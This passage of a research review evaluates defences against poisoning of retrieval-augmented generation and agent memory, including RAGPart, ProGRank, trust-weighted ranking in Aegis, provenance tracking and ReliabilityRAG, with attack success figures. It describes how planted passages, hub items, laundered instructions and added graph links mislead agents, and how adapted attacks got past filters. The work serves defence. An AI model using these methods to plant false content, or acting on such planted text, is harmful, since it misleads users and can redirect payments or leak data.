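| Natural Questions, ANCE | 63% | 1% | 7% | 55% | 18% | 35% |
| Natural Questions, multilingual E5 | 47% | 4% | 4% | 94% | 76% | 80% |
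| Natural Questions, GTE Large | 40% | 2% | 4% | 69% | 49% | 59% |
| FiQA, Contriever | 92% | 5% | 4% | 58% | 36% | 41% |
| FiQA, ANCE | 74% | 1% | 4% | 33% | 17% | 20% |
| FiQA, multilingual E5 | 47% | 4% | 5% | 79% | 60% | 67% |
| FiQA, GTE Large | 47% | 2% | 1% | 64% | 43% | 47% |

Both defences nearly eliminated exposure. The highest rate for any single attack was 14% with RAGPart and 9% with RAGMask. In a smaller test against multilingual E5, running the word optimisation for longer raised exposure from 16% to 90% without a defence, but exposure stayed at 6% or less with either defence.

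In tests by Pathmanathan and colleagues, RAGPart reduced honest retrieval by about a third on average in both collections, and RAGMask reduced it by about a sixth on Natural Questions and a quarter on FiQA. They describe these losses as minimal, but their figures do not support this. The losses affect every query, including the great majority that nobody is attacking.

More tolerant settings of RAGMask keep more honest documents but stop fewer attacks. In one FiQA test without a defence, the rewriting attack had 95% exposure and honest retrieval was 74%. The strictest setting gave 7% exposure and 66% honest retrieval, and the next gave 28% and 73%. The most tolerant setting should delete almost nothing, yet exposure was still only 57%. Something other than masking may therefore account for part of the measured benefit, but the paper does not explain the result.

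The version of RAGPart described above stores ten times as many embeddings, but does most of its computation in advance. RAGMask has to run the embedding model again for every query. Checking 20 documents of 200 tokens each, ten tokens at a time, would take 400 extra embeddings.

Pathmanathan and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimised against either defence. They argue that adapting to RAGPart would be difficult, but the rewriting attack they designed as a stress test targets the undefended embedding model.

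They also point out that neither defence can stop a document that is false but relevant. For example, a page that places Mount Everest in Spain is still about the mountain's location. Zou and colleagues' false passages on HotpotQA were of this kind and needed no added text to be retrieved.

### ProGRank

ProGRank also looks for scores that depend on a few fragile features. It leaves the documents unchanged and demotes those whose scores respond erratically to small disturbances:

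1. It disturbs each pair of query and document about 20 times, by hiding some of the document's tokens at random and switching off random parts of the embedding model.
2. Each time, it calculates a gradient, which describes how the similarity score would respond to small changes in a few of the model's internal parameters.
3. It measures how well the gradients agree in direction and how far the most unusual ones are from the average.
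4. It turns both measures into penalties and subtracts them from the document's similarity score.

The measure of agreement is

consistency = ‖average gradient‖ / √(average of ‖gradient‖²).

The penalty is the negative logarithm of the consistency. If every gradient is (1, 0), the consistency is 1 and the penalty is 0. If half are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), the consistency is 0.71 and the penalty is 0.35. When a document's score depends on a few optimised tokens, only some disturbances remove their effect, so its gradients should vary more than those of an unpoisoned document. *ProGRank* does not claim that every poisoned document behaves this way.

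The method also has a weight meant to concentrate penalties on high-scoring documents, since only those can enter the top k. As printed, the formula barely does this for cosine similarity, because a document 0.2 above the reference score gets a weight of 0.55 and one 0.2 below it gets 0.45.

The researchers tested ProGRank on 100 questions from each of three collections. For each question, they added poisoned passages to only 50 clean ones. On Natural Questions and MS MARCO, poisoned passages remained among the first 50 results for only about 30% of questions, so ProGRank ranked every poisoned passage below every clean one for the other 70%.

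### GRADA

GRADA (Zheng et al., 2025) builds a graph that links the retrieved documents by similarity, and it ranks documents higher if they resemble other retrieved documents. A document optimised for the query may be close to the query but unlike the honest documents about the same subject, so it should rank lower.

*ProGRank* includes a comparison with GRADA under the same conditions. Three small language models answered the questions using the top five passages, and another model judged whether the attack had succeeded. The table averages the results over three attacks: PoisonedRAG, LIAR-RAG and Joint-GCG. The last three rows show how closely answers match the reference answers when there is no attack, using a different measure for each collection.

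| Measure | Collection | No defence | ProGRank | GRADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | HotpotQA | 91% | 0% | 8% |
| Attack success | Natural Questions | 76% | 0% | 6% |
| Attack success | MS MARCO | 89% | 0% | 3% |
| Correct answers under attack | HotpotQA | 1% | 39% | 29% |
| Correct answers under attack | Natural Questions | 17% | 38% | 57% |
| Correct answers under attack | MS MARCO | 8% | 45% | 43% |
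| Answer quality without an attack | HotpotQA | 0.440 | 0.304 | 0.251 |
| Answer quality without an attack | Natural Questions | 0.175 | 0.225 | 0.150 |
| Answer quality without an attack | MS MARCO | 0.235 | 0.202 | 0.251 |

Stopping the false answer did not always restore the correct one. On Natural Questions, ProGRank blocked more attacks than GRADA, but the models answered correctly much less often with it. Without an attack, the defences reduced answer quality most on HotpotQA, by 31% with ProGRank and 43% with GRADA. HotpotQA questions draw on several articles, so losing one legitimate passage may be enough to spoil an answer. The smaller differences in the other two collections are uncertain because ProGRank's results there varied widely.

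ProGRank took an average of 4.7 seconds per query, and GRADA took 0.9. ProGRank also needs access to the embedding model's parameters, so if the model is private, the defender must use a substitute.

*ProGRank* is one of the few papers here to test a retrieval defence that stayed effective against an attacker who tried to evade it. Attack success ranged from 1.6% to 3.4% across collections. But the paper gives almost no detail on how the attacker adapted, and it does not report how well the adapted texts worked without the defence. The low rates could therefore mean that ProGRank is robust or that the adapted attack was weak. The comparison did not include an attacker adapted to GRADA.

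Filters that act after retrieval can use a nearly opposite signal. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) retrieves ten documents, groups similar ones and removes the most suspicious group of at least three. It treats close agreement within a group as suspicious because planted documents that support the same false answer often resemble one another more than legitimate documents do.

With five planted documents per question, average attack success against GuardRAG across six language models ranged from 0.8% to 16.2%, depending on the attack and the collection. The filter removed at most 10% of the honest documents retrieved. This loss appears smaller than RAGPart's, but the two papers measure it differently. GuardRAG is designed for groups of planted documents, so its results do not apply to attacks that plant only one.

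### Documents that match too many queries

A planted document that matches many unrelated queries is an artificial hub, and search engineers already have methods for suppressing natural hubs. Zhang, Suya and colleagues tested one of these methods, Querybank Normalisation. They applied it to a search that used text captions to find images, in which their altered image had ranked first for most queries.

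The method compares every item with a bank of typical queries and lists the items that rank highly for any of them. When a listed item comes first for a real query, the method adjusts the scores:

adjusted score = exp(βs) / (exp(βp₁) + … + exp(βp_K))

Here s is the item's similarity to the real query, p₁ to p_K are its similarities to the K bank queries it matches best, and β controls the strength of the correction. With β = 20 and K = 3, a hub with a similarity of 0.40 to the real query and to all three bank queries gets an adjusted score of 0.33. A legitimate item with a similarity of 0.35 to the real query, and 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 to the bank queries, gets 13.4 and ranks above the hub.

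The correction worked well against hubs aimed at all queries but poorly against those aimed at one topic. The table shows how often the altered image ranked first for the queries it targeted.

| Target of the altered image | No defence | Querybank Normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | 85.1% | 0% |
| Captions with similar embeddings | 100% | 95.3% |
| Captions that share a word | 28.6% | 22.9% |

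A topic-specific hub resembles an honest item in the feature the method examines, because both match the few bank queries on their topic and hardly any others. The correction even made the hubs in the second row harder to notice by cutting the share of all queries for which they ranked first from 8.6% to 0.1%.

Unlike most defences in this group, Querybank Normalisation does not harm retrieval when there is no attack. It raised the share of captions for which a correct image ranked first from 48.4% to 49.9%. But it can require a lot of computation, because the bank must represent what users will ask, which could take millions of queries, and the system must repeat the comparison whenever someone adds an item. Until it does, a new hub goes uncorrected. A faster version that uses only part of the bank let the universal hub into the top ten for 45.2% of queries, compared with 12.2% for the full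 version.

The topic-specific hubs evaded Querybank Normalisation even though Zhang, Suya and colleagues had not designed them to. The researchers did not test an attacker who adapted to this defence, but they did test one who adapted to a simpler defence, which compresses, blurs or otherwise alters each image before computing its embedding. These changes reduced correct first-place results by an average of 14.1%, and the adapted attacker's image still ranked first for 24.6% of queries.

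The experiment used images, so the exact rates may not apply to text search, but the difficulty with topic-specific hubs probably applies there too. An AI agent also writes its own queries, which makes it harder to assemble a representative bank of queries.

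## Tests of defences that judge documents by their source

A planted document can read exactly like a legitimate one, so some defences judge a text by where it came from, not how it reads. These defences involve three separate things. Provenance is the record of where a text came from and the channel it arrived through. Trust is a decision about how far to rely on that channel. Truth is whether the text is correct.

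A defence based on source works well only when most false texts arrive through distrusted channels and most useful ones through trusted channels. For example, a stranger's email may give the right date for a conference while the user gives the wrong one. A memory system can record who sent each message, and its operator can decide to trust the user more, but neither step shows which date is right.

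### Blocking sites that anyone can edit

The strictest policy is to discard every page that the public can write on. Zhang and colleagues tried this with the research agent Co-STORM by blocking eight websites with user-generated content and rerunning their 176 questions. Their forum attack cannot work if the agent never receives the altered pages, so the remaining question was how much blocking the sites would worsen the reports.

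Co-STORM did not run extra searches to replace what it lost. The average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and the number of citations from 14.9 to 12.9. A language model graded the reports from 1 to 5 for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the mean grade fell only from 4.30 to 4.26. The diversity of the sources, measured as 1 minus their average similarity, fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

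The paper's abstract says that blocking degrades the reports, but a drop of 0.04 points is weak support for that. Zhang and colleagues doubt the measures because the grades mainly reflect how well the underlying language model writes, whatever its material, and because the diversity score does not fully capture what sets forum posts apart, such as informal language and first-hand experience. A well-written report on cancelling an internet service could earn a high grade without including any customer's account of doing it. It is therefore unclear how much blocking harms the reports.

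Blocking also removes honest advice along with planted text. It misses editable sites not on the list, ordinary sites that someone has broken into, and pages on an attacker's own website, which AI search products sometimes cite. Liu and colleagues found that most of these products' top sources accept posts from the public, so a complete list might have to exclude much of what the products use.

### False memories that passed content screening

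Trust-weighted ranking is a milder policy that keeps untrusted texts in the corpus but adds a score for the source's trust level to each text's relevance score. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested this policy on Aegis, an open-source memory system for agents made by Karunanidhi's company, Quantify Labs. Aegis labels each memory by the channel it came through. It treats what the user says as internal, and web pages, tool outputs and notes from other agents as untrusted.

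The test used LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about facts mentioned in long chat histories. Each question had its own memory of about 250 short exchanges, from which Aegis retrieved 15 for Claude Sonnet 5 to answer from. For each of 120 questions, a language model wrote three ordinary-looking exchanges that stated a false answer, for example that the user had 15 Spotify playlists when the real number was 20.

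These 360 false memories made up 1.2% of the corpus and cut accuracy from 0.850 to 0.300. They filled three of the fifteen retrieved places (20%), so all three false memories for each question reached the model, and one of the three always ranked first.

Karunanidhi describes the attack as the weakest of its kind because nobody optimised the text against the embedding model. The attacker still had a large advantage, because the model that wrote the false memories was given the question and its true answer, and it reused the question's wording. An outsider who knew only the topic would probably do worse.

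Aegis screens every memory before storing it. It checks the structure, searches for passwords and other secrets, applies rules for spotting injected instructions and, for untrusted content, can consult a language model. This screening refused none of the 360 false memories, although with its best classifier it caught 83.2% of the prompt injections from the InjecAgent benchmark. That version had a false alarm rate of 3.5% on harmless text containing suspicious words. The abstract pairs the 83.2% with a false alarm rate of 1.5%, which comes from a different version that caught 62.0% of the injections.

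The screening failed because the false memories contained no instructions. The playlist memory was wrong only in its number, so a filter would need the correct number to detect the error.

Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, prove a general limit of this kind. Take any system that sees a text but not who wrote it. Let p_L be the probability that it accepts a legitimate record and p_A the probability that it accepts a forged one. Then

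p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A).

The right-hand side is the total variation distance, which measures how different the two kinds of record are as text. It is 0 if they are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. When a forger matches the format and typical values of legitimate records, the distance is 0, so a system that accepts 90% of legitimate records also accepts 90% of forged ones. The theorem covers systems that authorise an agent's actions, but the same reasoning applies to screening. Comparing a new memory with older ones could reveal a conflict, but a genuine update conflicts with older memories too.

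### How much similarity trust can outweigh

Aegis ranks memories by a weighted sum:

score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust + smaller terms.

The trust value is 0 for an untrusted memory and 0.7 for an internal one. Suppose an internal memory has similarity a to the query and an untrusted one has similarity b. If the smaller terms are equal, the internal memory ranks higher when

w_s × a + 0.7 × w_t > w_s × b, or b − a < 0.7 × w_t / w_s.

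The right-hand side is the margin, the largest similarity advantage that trust can offset. Aegis shipped with a trust weight of 0.15 and a similarity weight of 0.60, which gives a margin of 0.175. The false memories had a similarity advantage of 0.32 over the genuine evidence, so the defence could not work. Karunanidhi then raised the trust weight to 0.35 and lowered the similarity weight to 0.45, which widened the margin to 0.544.

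With the shipped settings, a trusted memory with a similarity of 0.50 scores 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.405.

| Memory | Similarity | Score as shipped | Score after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted and correct | 0.50 | 0.405 | 0.470 |
| Untrusted and false | 0.82 | 0.492 | 0.369 |
| Untrusted and correct | 0.95 | 0.570 | 0.4275 |

The correction ranks the trusted memory above the false one, but also above an accurate untrusted memory that matches the query almost perfectly. An untrusted memory scores at most 0.45, even with a similarity of 1, so any trusted memory with a similarity above about 0.46 outranks every untrusted memory.

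The measured results follow the arithmetic:

| Test | Accuracy | Share of retrieved memories that were false | Questions with a false memory ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.850 | 0% | 0% |
| Attack, no trust weighting | 0.300 | 20.0% | 100% |
| Attack, shipped weights | 0.317 | 20.0% | 87% |
| Attack, corrected weights | 0.475 | 8.8% | 2% |

With the shipped weights, the agent answered 38 of the 120 questions correctly instead of 36, a difference that chance easily explains. The corrected weights recovered only about a third of the lost accuracy.

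### When honest evidence is untrusted

In this first experiment, the false memories were exactly the ones labelled untrusted, so the label identified the attack perfectly. Karunanidhi ran two more tests to remove that advantage.

One test kept the false memories and also labelled about a fifth of the harmless memories as untrusted. As a result, about 94% of the memories labelled untrusted were harmless, but the corrected weights still raised accuracy from 0.317 to 0.700. Karunanidhi warns that this is a best case, because none of the relabelled memories contained an answer, so ranking them lower also removed distractions.

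The other test had no false memories. Karunanidhi labelled the memories that contained the answers as untrusted, as if the agent had read them on a web page. Accuracy fell from 0.858 without trust weighting to 0.042 (5 correct answers out of 120) with the corrected weights. None of the relevant memories reached the top 15 for any question. The agent at least failed safely, since about 96% of its answers said that it did not know.

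With the corrected weights, false memories kept 8.8% of the places in the first experiment, while honest untrusted evidence got none. Both kinds lose 0.245 points against a trusted memory, but the attacker's text resembled the question more closely, so some of it still scored high enough to be selected.

Few real systems would receive all their evidence through untrusted channels. Karunanidhi expects the damage to grow in proportion to the share of evidence that is untrusted, so a system with 10% of its evidence in untrusted memories would fail to answer about 10% of the questions it could otherwise answer. Someone could also exploit the rule by routing true information through an untrusted channel, which would make that information almost impossible to retrieve.

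Karunanidhi concludes that no trust weight is usable in this kind of formula, but measured only two. A margin of 0.35, for example, would have exceeded this attacker's advantage while excluding less of the honest material. The argument for the general claim is that an attacker's similarity advantage is about as large as the normal spread of similarities in a memory, so a margin wide enough to exceed the advantage also covers the spread. That is plausible for this system, and an attacker who optimised the text could gain more than 0.32. But embedding models differ in how widely they spread similarities, and the experiment used only one.

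### A cap on untrusted items

As an alternative, Karunanidhi proposes capping the number of untrusted memories among those retrieved. An attacker's memories could not exceed the cap, however similar they were to the query, and legitimate untrusted memories would not automatically be excluded. Karunanidhi has not built or tested such a cap.

The existing results suggest that the size of the cap would matter a great deal. The attack needed only three of the fifteen places, so a cap of three would have changed nothing. A cap of one would have let in fewer false memories, but the remaining place would still have gone to a false one, because it was the highest-scoring untrusted memory in these tests. A cap therefore helps most when trusted memories also contain the answer and can outnumber the false claim. When all the evidence is untrusted, the attacker and the honest sources compete for the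 same few places.

### Multiplying by a reliability score

A defence can also multiply a document's similarity by a reliability score for its source, instead of adding the two. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this on 120 health documents, ten of them deliberately false. They set the reliability scores by hand, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed work to 0.40 for user-generated text and 0.30 for AI-generated text. A user-generated post with a similarity of 0.90 scores 0.36, so a peer-reviewed article needs a similarity of only 0.38 to outrank it.

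Over ten queries, the share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72. The number of false documents changed much less, from 16 of the 50 places to 14, falling for four queries and rising for two. Every query had at least one false document in its top five both before and after the change.

A penalty this heavy should have removed more of the false documents. It probably didn't because such a small collection has too few reliable documents on each topic to fill the top five. The false documents were also harder to suppress when they were labelled as coming from a more reliable source. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon call their results exploratory, which is fair because they used only ten queries.

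### How an untrusted origin gets lost

All these ranking schemes depend on the label being right. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three ways in which text from an untrusted source can come to look trustworthy, which the paper calls laundering:

- The agent summarises an untrusted page in its own words and stores the summary as its own note.
- A trusted tool returns content that an attacker supplied.
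- Several planted texts repeat the same claim and appear to confirm one another.

Suppose an agent reads a web page that contains a hidden instruction to leak customer data when a certain subject comes up. If the agent's notes preserve the instruction but not its source, the agent may follow it weeks later as if it were its own plan.

Fei and colleagues, who proved the limit on text-only checks, found that existing products routinely lose this kind of information. Long-running agents summarise earlier parts of a conversation when their context fills up. In all 1,108 automatic cases they recorded in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, the model-written summary appeared in the position of a user's message. A security check that reads the user's latest message to decide what the agent may do would therefore read the summary instead.

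They tested the consequences in a scenario where the user had named the account for a rent payment and a planted notice gave a different one. Permissions derived from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when one language model wrote the permissions and 59% when another did. Permissions derived from the user's own words never allowed it. Their remedy authenticates the user's messages on arrival and passes them unchanged to the security check, while the agent continues to read the summary.

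In Louck's broader remedy, the system records the origin of each memory when it arrives, based on the channel it came through and never on its content. Anything derived from untrusted material stays untrusted, including the agent's own summaries and the output of a trusted tool that received such material. An untrusted memory can lead to a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the user approves that specific action or two independent trusted sources confirm the relevant detail, and copies of a planted claim do not count as confirmation, however many there are.

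Louck compared this rule with simplified versions of other defences, using eight language models. The table shows how often the attacker's action went ahead.

| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack, average of three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Judging whether the content looks harmful | 0% | 68% |
| Tracking which memories derive from which | 0% | 47% |
| Tracking untrusted data within one session only | 84% | 68% |
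| Louck's origin rule | 0% | 0% |

The rule also allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. In a separate test, Louck varied the strictness of a language model that judged content. The model stopped every laundered attack only at the setting that also blocked every legitimate action. At the strictest setting that allowed all legitimate actions, 25.9% of the attacks succeeded.

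The rule forbids exactly the actions that the attacks try to trigger, so the zeros in the last row mainly confirm that the software applies the rule correctly. Louck also used a program to check every reachable state of a small formal model with three memories and up to two sessions. The argument that the result holds for larger systems was partly worked out by hand.

Both the tests and the proof assume that the system assigns each origin correctly at the start and that the confirming sources are independent. When Louck simulated an attacker who controlled two independent trusted sources, 67% of attacks succeeded. Requiring three confirmations brought the success rate back to zero, but would make the agent ask the user for approval more often.

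The remedy protects only the agent's actions. It does not change which memories the agent retrieves, and Louck states that untrusted memories can still influence what the agent says. The false playlist count in Karunanidhi's experiment would therefore still reach the user, as would a recommendation for an invented restaurant.

### Authentic records in a manipulated selection

Correct labels on every retrieved record are not always enough either. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory*, studied memories that several people or agents share. These systems link records that mention the same people or things. One of them, HippoRAG2, starts from the subjects of a query, follows the links, and gives the highest rank to the records it reaches most often.

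A participant who adds links can change which of another participant's records the agent reads. In tests on HippoRAG2, six added links changed the top five results for 32% to 50% of queries, depending on the collection. In the attack the researchers define, none of the attacker's text reaches the agent. Every record in the results is authentic and comes from a trusted writer, so checking each record's author does not detect the attack.

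Discarding retrieved records that lie close to a suspicious link made retrieval less accurate. In an attack that promoted one wrong record, the correct record stayed in the top five for 17% of queries with this filter, compared with 50% with no defence. The attacker's links ended next to the victim's own records, so the filter discarded those as well.

The researchers' own rule instead acts before the ranking, counting a participant's links only where they connect to that participant's own records. With this rule, the correct record stayed in the top five for about 59% of queries, the same as without an attack. The rule did not reduce ordinary retrieval in this test, but it did reduce it by up to 3.2 percentage points in other collections. Refusing everything the other participant wrote reduced it by 17.9 points, because more than half of the questions needed something that person had said.

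The same paper tests a cap on one writer's share of the links around each person or thing, rather than on the number of retrieved items, as in Karunanidhi's test. Fei and colleagues write that this cap weakened the attack without stopping it, but their figures show that in four of the six attack patterns, the correct record reached the top five less often with the cap than with no defence.

### Search rank as a sign of reliability

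Web search engines do not usually supply a trust label, but they do rank pages, and they have spent decades fighting attempts to manipulate the ranking. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, use rank as a sign of reliability and combine it with a test of whether the documents agree. Their method works in four steps:

1. The language model answers the question separately from each retrieved document.
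2. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions.
3. The system finds the largest group of documents whose answers do not contradict one another. If several groups are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents.
4. The language model answers again, using only that group.

If five documents arrive and the largest consistent groups are {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5}, the system picks the first group. For ten documents, the method needs ten extra answers from the language model and 45 comparisons.

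If the contradiction checker never errs and fewer than half of the documents are malicious, the method keeps exactly the honest ones. Shen and colleagues also prove that, with an imperfect checker, the chance of selecting any malicious document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows, provided that at most a fifth of them are malicious and the checker's error rates are low enough.

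The proof requires the checker to have low error rates. With m honest documents, the chance that it wrongly reports a contradiction between two of them must be below 1/(2m), which is 6.25% for eight documents and 0.625% for eighty. With eight honest documents and a false alarm rate close to that limit, the checker may miss at most about 14% of the contradictions between honest and malicious answers. The checker used in the paper is about 91% accurate on an ordinary benchmark and 70% accurate on a deliberately difficult one. Those benchmarks do not measure quite the same errors, but they give little reason to think that the proof's conditions hold in practice. The proof also assumes that errors on different pairs are independent, but a single misleading document could cause errors in many pairs.

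The experimental results are more encouraging than the theorem. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini with ten retrieved documents, one of which the researchers replaced with a prompt injection. Scores for the first two tasks are percentages of correct answers, and the score for the third is a quality rating out of 100.

| Task | Defence | No attack | First document attacked | Tenth document attacked |
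|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about recent news | None | 77 | 49 | 64 |
| Questions about recent news | ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 |
| Natural Questions | None | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 |
| Natural Questions | ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 |
| Writing biographies | None | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| Writing biographies | ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

The defence reduced performance very little when there was no attack, and few of the filters that look for abnormal documents can match this. It protected better against an attack on the last document than on the first, as would be expected since it favours high-ranked documents.

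A version for larger result sets relies more heavily on rank. It draws 20 random pairs of documents from the top 50, giving each document 90% of the weight of the one above it, and compares the resulting answers. The first document therefore has about a 99% chance of appearing in at least one pair, and the fiftieth has about a 2% chance. So accuracy on Natural Questions stayed at 68.6% when the last document was malicious but fell to 60.8% when the first one was.

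Rank is a useful signal only if high positions are harder for attackers to capture than low ones. Shen and colleagues assume they are. That is reasonable for a new page on a subject that many established sites cover, but much less so in a data void or when an attacker comments on a forum thread that already ranks well, as in the Cornell attack.

The method also requires the malicious answer to contradict the honest ones. Shen and colleagues argue that it will, because an attacker wants a result that the honest documents would not produce. This is true of a false answer to a factual question, but may not be true of a recommendation, since a page can add a restaurant to a list without contradicting pages that praise others.

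Agreement between answers is also weak evidence when they all draw on the same documents. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence with three layers. The first screens documents as they enter the corpus, the second ranks the retrieved ones by a trust score that includes their provenance, and the third compares the answers of three language models from different companies. The defence cut attack success from 79% to 1% against the original PoisonedRAG texts on Natural Questions.

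The researchers then adapted the attack to the first layer, and all 500 planted documents they tested got past it. The other two layers did not make up for the failure. Attack success on Natural Questions was 62% with the full defence and 56% with none, and on HotpotQA it was 85% with the full defence and 86% with none. Agreement among the three models reached 0.96 in a setting where nearly every attack succeeded, because all three had read the same poisoned documents. ReliabilityRAG avoids this problem by getting a separate answer from each document.

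Mohanty and colleagues expected their second and third layers to work as long as poisoned documents made up less than half of the results, but on Natural Questions the measured limit was about 21%. One poisoned document among five led to the false answer for 13% of questions, and two led to it for 42%.
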